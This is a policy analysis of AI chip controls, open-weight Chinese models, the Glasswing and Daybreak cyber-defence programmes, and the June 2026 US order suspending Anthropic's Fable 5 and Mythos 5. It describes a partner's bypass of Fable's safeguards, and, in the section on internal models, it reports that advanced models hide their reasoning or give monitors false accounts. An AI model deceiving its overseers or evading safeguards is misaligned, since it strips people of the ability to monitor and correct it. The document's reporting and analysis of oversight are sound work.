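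Some chips reach China without deception. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, the government stopped presuming it would refuse H200 exports to China and began judging each application separately. It therefore relaxed control over direct sales ten months before it tightened control over rentals. China also makes its own chips. Zhipu trained an earlier model, GLM-5, entirely on Huawei hardware, according to *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*.

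Amodei still considers chip controls the most efficient measure, because China's chip production is limited. He is probably right that they restrain Chinese developers more than anything else the United States can do alone. But they may also encourage those developers to publish their models' weights. A company with few chips struggles to serve many users while it trains its next model, and publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware.

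### From training to private download

Once a Chinese developer has enough computing power, American law can do little to control what it does next. Companies that host models can make distillation harder, but the developer can still use published methods, its own data and the outputs of other open-weight models. The United States also cannot stop the developer from publishing a model, but it can threaten a penalty afterwards. That threat will deter a company that wants American customers or suppliers more than one that has already lost them.

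The November rule also removed an export-control category that the US government had created for model weights in January 2025 and never enforced. The category applied to technology leaving American control, so keeping it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing a model trained in China.

Hosting sites are easier to regulate, although MacCarthy concedes that foreign ones would keep their copies. The proposal to make American hosts liable could have had nearly the same effect as ordering them to remove K3, since no host can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws. Some customers might then switch to Moonshot's own service, sending a Chinese company data that an American host could have kept in the United States.

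An Entity List designation would affect business users less directly than talk of a "ban" suggests. The list controls what others may send to a company, and someone who downloads a model file from a third party sends the developer nothing. Axios reports that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. For copies already on other people's servers, this would happen largely because lawyers were cautious and customers were worried.

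Procurement bans are clearer, because an agency can put conditions in its contracts, but finding the models is difficult. The Senate's defence bill would cover "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted one. This would close a loophole, but a contractor may not know that a component it bought contains a renamed Chinese model. The House committee found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

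These bans could reduce spying, hidden faults and dependence in government systems. They would do almost nothing to prevent cyberattacks or the use of biological weapons because, as Amodei argues, attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. Enforcing a ban on private downloaders would be even harder, although few of them own the hardware to run a model as large as K3.

### The companies' positions

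On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter, which never mentions China, and reports more than 270 signatories by early August. The signatories concede that publishing weights carries risks, but argue that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. They also fear that reliance on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They want targeted legal measures against unlawful copying through distillation, but no broad restriction of the technique.

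Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both mainly sell closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not sign, which strengthened suspicions that it wanted a ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed developers of asking the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. An anonymous source told Axios that leading developers or their allies brought officials a new idea for a ban every three to five months.

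Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies prefer rules aimed at specific risks and misuse. Their interests differ, however. Open-weight models create customers for Nvidia's chips, which is one reason it has invested in Reflection AI, an American developer of such models. Anthropic competes with open-weight models, and the controls on chips and distillation that it supports would hold back its cheapest competitors even without a ban.

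That interest does not make Amodei's argument wrong. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that an attacker could use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, because they rely mostly on experience with software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it in days.

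Amodei would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and base release decisions on the results. Unlike a ban on Chinese models, this would treat Chinese and American developers equally. But a failed test would not prevent a model's release if the developer's government allowed it anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need China's agreement.

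### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He does not think this commits them to allowing the next release.

In a speech on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", but he also told his audience to strengthen awareness of risk, keep AI secure and controllable, and guard against loss of control. Many observers took the speech as a promise to keep publishing open weights, though Chinese planners had already used the phrase "open source and openness" in 2017, before modern language models existed. Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them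 for open weights.

China benefits considerably from publishing its models. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world and brought attention and investment to young companies, and they may win customers for Chinese cloud services. They also put pressure on the prices of American companies, whose government is restricting China's access to chips. In the same speech, Xi promised AI cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Open-weight models give him something to offer countries that cannot train their own. The House committee sees this as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, but an American ban on business use would not change what those countries can choose.

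Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. He thinks it entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would change officials' minds. Amodei sees a similar opportunity in biology, since a pandemic would threaten China as much as anyone. An agreement between the two governments on shared dangers could restrict publication itself, which the United States cannot do by controlling chips or its own purchases.

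## Claude Mythos Preview: early access for chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026, three months before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which would give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The model was better at hacking than Kimi K3, and Anthropic chose not to release it to the public.

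### Who got the model

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning, so it would be hard to train a model that programs equally well but cannot break into computers. Within weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

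Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release models of this class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only as a hosted service, to search their own code and open-source code for flaws and to test their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

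In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A few members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic was investigating whether they had got in through a supplier's systems. The forum members reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and the company hosting a model can cut off such users.

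### What the partners found

After about a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

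In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details. Anthropic has a sound reason for withholding them, because publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look. But withholding the details leaves outsiders relying on totals from a company that is selling the model.

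AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes independent tests in which Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at the 32-step simulated attack later used to test Kimi K3. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before. These tests measure the ability to break into undefended networks, so they do not settle Schneier's point about finding flaws, but they support Anthropic's decision to be careful.

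### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI restricted its own hacking-capable models less. It released GPT-5.5 in late April. On 7 May it began a limited preview of a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Both models became part of Daybreak, its programme for defenders. CyberScoop describes three levels of access: the standard model for general business use, a version for security professionals doing defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under tighter control.

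OpenAI therefore withheld only the versions with fewer safeguards under Daybreak, while Anthropic at first withheld the whole model under Glasswing. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach on 9 June, when it released Fable 5 to the public and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. Fable 5 passes some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model.

OpenAI also put more emphasis on repairs. In a project called Patch the Planet, it works with the security firm Trail of Bits to check each finding and to write and test a repair before the software's maintainers review it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 858 findings in 41 open-source projects and 263 repairs, of which 143 were accepted. OpenAI has offered $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers.

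### The defenders-first argument

Both programmes depend on the same argument. A new model can find software flaws that people have missed for years, and it will find them for attackers as well as defenders. If defenders have it first, they can search their software, report what they find, write fixes (patches) and get users to install them. Meanwhile, the developer can improve the model's safeguards. By the time the developer releases the model, or a rival publishes a similar one, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit.

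Finding a flaw does not make anyone safer until it is repaired and users install the repair. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders find all of them on the first day. The table counts a flaw as closed only when users have installed the repair.

| Repairs installed per day (invented figures) | Flaws still open if attackers get a similar model on day 60 | Flaws still open if they get it on day 180 |
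|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 820 |
| 4 | 760 | 280 |
| 6 | 640 | 0 (defenders finish on day 167) |

Faster repairs or a longer delay would change the numbers in this table, but a model that searched ten times faster would not. Each repaired flaw protects the people who use that program, but an attacker may need only one of the 280 that remain in the middle row.

Reporting a flaw can put users at greater risk for a while, because attackers can study the public fix before everyone has installed it, as the GLM-5.3 experiment with Firefox showed.

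### How fast defenders repaired the flaws

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087, of which maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had doubled to 12%, but the number reported and not known to be patched had almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

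These numbers probably make the backlog look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and some had received the reports only recently. Anthropic had sent more than 3,000 of the findings directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms.

Many real flaws are also less serious than the model estimated. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when its detailed record listed only 202. In November Anthropic lowered some totals after finding that many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this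 dashboard* (2026).

Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as those maintainers were known to have patched by November. The companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, however. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. For many organisations, having staff to make repairs may therefore matter more than access to the strongest model.

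### How long the head start lasted

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GPT-5.5 had already come close. It was released about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement and completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, half as many as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not simply give attackers this ability, but Anthropic was no longer the only company deciding who could use a model of roughly this strength.

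Open-weight models are a better test of when the head start ends. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking, which would put a downloadable equivalent between August and November 2026 if open-weight models could match April's unusually large jump.

On that timetable, the head start was long enough for companies like Mozilla to fix many flaws, but too short for much of the open-source software that they and everyone else rely on. Attackers with the next generation of models could otherwise have exploited the flaws that defenders fixed, so early access was still better than releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

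### Who was left out

Anthropic chose partners whose software many other people use. A small firm benefits when it installs a repaired version of Windows or Firefox, but it gets no help with programs it wrote itself. In June, when about 200 organisations were in the programme, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

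Volunteer maintainers could apply for access, but many of them mainly received a stream of bug reports from Glasswing. Several told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people. Patch the Planet is a better way to help them because it gives maintainers a tested fix along with the bug report, but it covers only a few dozen projects.

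Most countries had no partner. The first group apparently included no European institutions, according to Payment Expert (2026). In late April, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access. According to The Next Web, the bank argued that European banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was due to become the first EU body with access in June (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). British banks were still waiting in mid-July, although AISI, a British government institute, had tested the model months earlier. Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, reports that a government adviser took the banks' lack of access as a reason for Britain to build its own AI capabilities.

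A US government order in June also led to the temporary suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

In August Anthropic began offering more defenders the model's results without direct access to it. A business customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than letting people instruct the model themselves. The approach is a promising way to widen access, but anyone can get a copy of open-source code to scan, and a list of its flaws could help an intruder as well as a maintainer.

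Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer of the usual blocks on security work.

### The company as gatekeeper

Even a well-run programme of this kind gives a private company unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Companies that sell security products were especially eager, because a competitor with the model might find flaws they could not. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell such products, were among the launch partners.

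Anthropic had defensible reasons for choosing these companies, since their products protect many other organisations. But it was also deciding which companies would gain an advantage over their rivals, and it expected to charge them for the model once their free credits ran out. Axios notes that selective access lets AI companies keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while still making money from those abilities. Anthropic's decision may also harm a hospital that it leaves out, even if the hospital was never a customer.

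Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from rejected applicants. The US government has since helped choose early users, which makes the choice less private but does little for defenders in other countries.

### Models that stay inside the company

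Glasswing at least gave outsiders access to the model. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept future frontier models for internal use, as some of their employees have discussed, nobody else could use those models to defend themselves. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate, who described unreleased models that are very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these people think companies should stop training new models altogether.

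One proposal is that companies keep the models and sell what they produce, through products for business, science or mathematics. This would extend the approach of Anthropic's August scanning service to many other fields. Customers would get many of the benefits, but the company would decide which problems its best model worked on. The unreleased models have also become much better at AI research, so a company could use them to build their successors while everyone else worked with weaker ones. Its lead might then grow without the public or its rivals knowing its size.

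Releasing a model widely could be worse than restricting it. Mills reports that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. If a developer cannot reliably control a model in its own tests, selling access to millions of people would be reckless, even if it seemed fair. OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Such risks are reasons to hold a model back, but they do not justify letting the company alone decide when to do so.

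Both companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The four organisations also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

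Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous internal model, or to exaggerate a danger to justify keeping a profitable model to itself. But they depend on the company for access, and these arrangements do not let them order a release, stop a training run or decide which hospitals and banks get help first.

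## The June 2026 US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. The controls lasted 18 days. The United States had applied export controls to AI chips for years, but had never used them to withdraw a model already in use.

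### From launch to return

| Date | Event | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Open to the public | Open to a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes controls | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | The department approves a list of trusted organisations | Still off | Back for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
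| 30 June | The department lifts the controls | Back worldwide from 1 July | Back for approved organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, which in export law includes everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Some of Anthropic's own employees fell into this category.

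A company can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Any mistake could have brought a penalty, so Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but it is hard to see what else Anthropic could have done that evening. Even the few organisations with Mythos 5 employ foreigners, and when Lutnick restored access for some of these organisations, he had to exempt their foreign employees explicitly.

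### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, normally works through published rules. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, confidentially notifying it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

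Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, section 744.22, is a regulation against exports that would help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits the order poorly, because Lutnick barred people from every country and did not say what military intelligence use he feared. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

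The department also relied on the deemed-export rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a Californian company gives controlled chip designs to an engineer from India, the rule treats this as an export to India, even if the designs never leave the country. The rule applies only when someone releases "technology" or source code to the foreign person.

### Whether hosted use is an export

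People who use Fable 5 never see its weights, design or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic releases the model to them. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The same reasoning weakens the case for calling use from abroad an export, since the weights stay on American servers.

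The department's best reply is that distillation might let users slowly extract the model through ordinary access. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which is also possible but laborious. The deemed-export rule excludes object code despite that possibility. Distillation also takes very many requests, so it is a better reason to control bulk extraction than to bar a foreign student from asking a single question.

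Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible, depending on what it is trying to control. Model weights fit export law best, but a control on the weights of a hosted model would affect only the developer's foreign employees. The government could also control particular answers. Its rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that helped someone build it might count as technology. A ban on all foreign access would then be a precaution, which the department could justify only if Anthropic's safeguards did not reliably block such answers.

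Lutnick's letter does not use that legal theory, though the theory is reasonable. Harvard Law Review notes that he named the two models and did not mention any category of answers or any controlled item that such answers might help build. The department therefore had a much better argument for restricting dangerous answers than for the order it issued.

The government briefly had an export rule written for AI models. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the export-control list and capped chip exports to many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". BIS formally removed the unused category for weights in November 2026. The rule would not have stopped foreigners from using a model hosted in the United States. The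 Trump administration thus rejected a general control on weights as too burdensome, and a year later imposed a much broader restriction on one company.

### Congress and the Legion lawsuit

The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy. The research group IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. That version might therefore not cover a finished model such as Fable 5.

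The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by early December, when the committee's chairman agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export law and that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from economic sanctions.

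The claim of existential harm is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and Legion's competitors lost it too. The legal arguments are stronger, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court ruled on those arguments. A court may now find nothing left to decide, as happened when the government relaxed its encryption rules during Daniel Bernstein's case. If it does, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

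### What officials and Anthropic saw

Officials did not publish their evidence, so their side of the dispute comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. On this account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

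The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard but thought the result was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, the company described a few minor, already known software flaws and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

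Anthropic's later, less dismissive account added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tried the same problems on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

This argument is about marginal risk, and it is a good one if the tests were sound, because the order could not keep an ability from attackers who could get it from several other models. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts judging marginal risk with restricting any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. He takes the second approach seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That matters less for a hosted model, which Anthropic was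 able to withdraw within hours.

But Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a patient attacker might have got further from the same starting point. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. A more general way past the safeguards could therefore have exposed abilities that no rival offered. Anthropic reported that nobody had found one, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic represented their view accurately, the department's own experts had more confidence in Fable than the order implied.

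It is also puzzling that the order covers Mythos 5. The vetted organisations that use Mythos already have a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards is no reason to cut them off. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That would explain the decision, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with the company.

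### Speed, reasons and review

There is a good case for letting a government suspend a hosted model quickly. A hearing could take too long if officials believe attackers are about to use the model. The company can also undo a mistaken suspension by turning the model back on. But these reasons justify only a short suspension. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the licence requirement had no end date.

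Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk and whether other models had the same ability. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, who would decide to restore access, and by what criteria. They pointed out that the 2018 Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control, and asked whether the department had complied.

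The department should have been able to answer most of these questions before it sent the letter. CAISI already tests frontier models before their release, but as Hoefer observes, no published standard connects the results of such tests to particular restrictions. Without one, each letter becomes a precedent, and together the letters can add up to a set of rules that nobody has debated.

A standard would also have to allow for imperfect safeguards. AI Village, a group that organises public tests of AI safeguards, argues in its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* that determined attackers can get around the safeguards of any large language model. If one successful attempt were enough to justify withdrawing a model, the government could withdraw every large language model.

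Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The safeguards that courts have required for other licensing systems would have suited this case. For example, the department could have suspended the models immediately, but with the suspension lapsing after a week unless the department gave a judge its reasons.

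### Defenders, foreign staff and users abroad

The shutdown inconvenienced most customers, who could still use Anthropic's older models, but it did more harm to security work. According to AI Village, attackers now exploit newly reported flaws much sooner than they used to, and many independent and open-source developers use AI to keep up. Many of these developers are not US citizens. Britain's AISI also lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

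The order shut out some of the Anthropic staff who might have repaired the safeguard. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, claim that such a rule locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover. Even so, a lasting rule would make it much harder to recruit foreign researchers, who could not work on the models until they became permanent residents.

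The order also gave foreign governments and businesses a reason to avoid American models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three releases in the following days, by Z.ai, the city of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana, as responses to the order. None of the three developers could have trained a model that quickly, so the order can only have influenced the timing and advertising of the releases. Sakana promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls, which suggests it expected customers to worry about them.

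Foreign buyers who want protection from a US order will often choose a Chinese open-weight model, because those are the strongest models that nobody can switch off. The order may therefore have helped Chinese developers, whose influence the US government was trying to limit.

### The earlier dispute with the Pentagon

Many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the two had been fighting since the start of the year. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop those limits, and it refused on the 26th. On 3 March he formally declared its models a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered their removal from its systems within 180 days,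 according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, and the courts have disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

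In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) says the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms. Lin's ruling remained in effect. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

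The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to be suspicious of the June order, but it doesn't prove the suspicion right. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and presented it as confirmation that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also mentions reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

On the other hand, a different department issued the order, and the warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic. Later in June, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. This supports the officials' claim that they issued an order because Anthropic had refused a request. The available evidence does not settle whether hostility influenced the decision. If Lutnick had given his reasons, outsiders could have checked whether they applied equally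 to Anthropic's competitors.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to close the gap Amazon had found. It blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

According to Sobhan, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls because Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

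Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will notify officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

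Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The larger concession is that officials gained a role in its future releases without any new law, and they kept a strong means of enforcing that role. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's products at will.

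Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate methods of bypassing safeguards. Its draft considers how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed over whether they were discussing a cyber weapon or a few minor flaws. But companies that sell AI models should not be the only ones to set the scale, since comparing a method with existing tools favours any developer whose competitors have already released something similar.

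None of the published commitments concerned nationality. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, foreigners could use it on the same terms as Americans, with the same new classifier. Nationality had mattered because export law was the power available to the government. The problem officials described was a weakness in the safeguards, which an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign one.

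## Government review before release: Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. President Trump signed it ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order disclaims any power to license AI models, but by the end of the month OpenAI was holding back a model at officials' request.

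### What the order set up

Compulsory review had gained support in the spring, around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to an article in Just Security, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days for review, longer than a product cycle.

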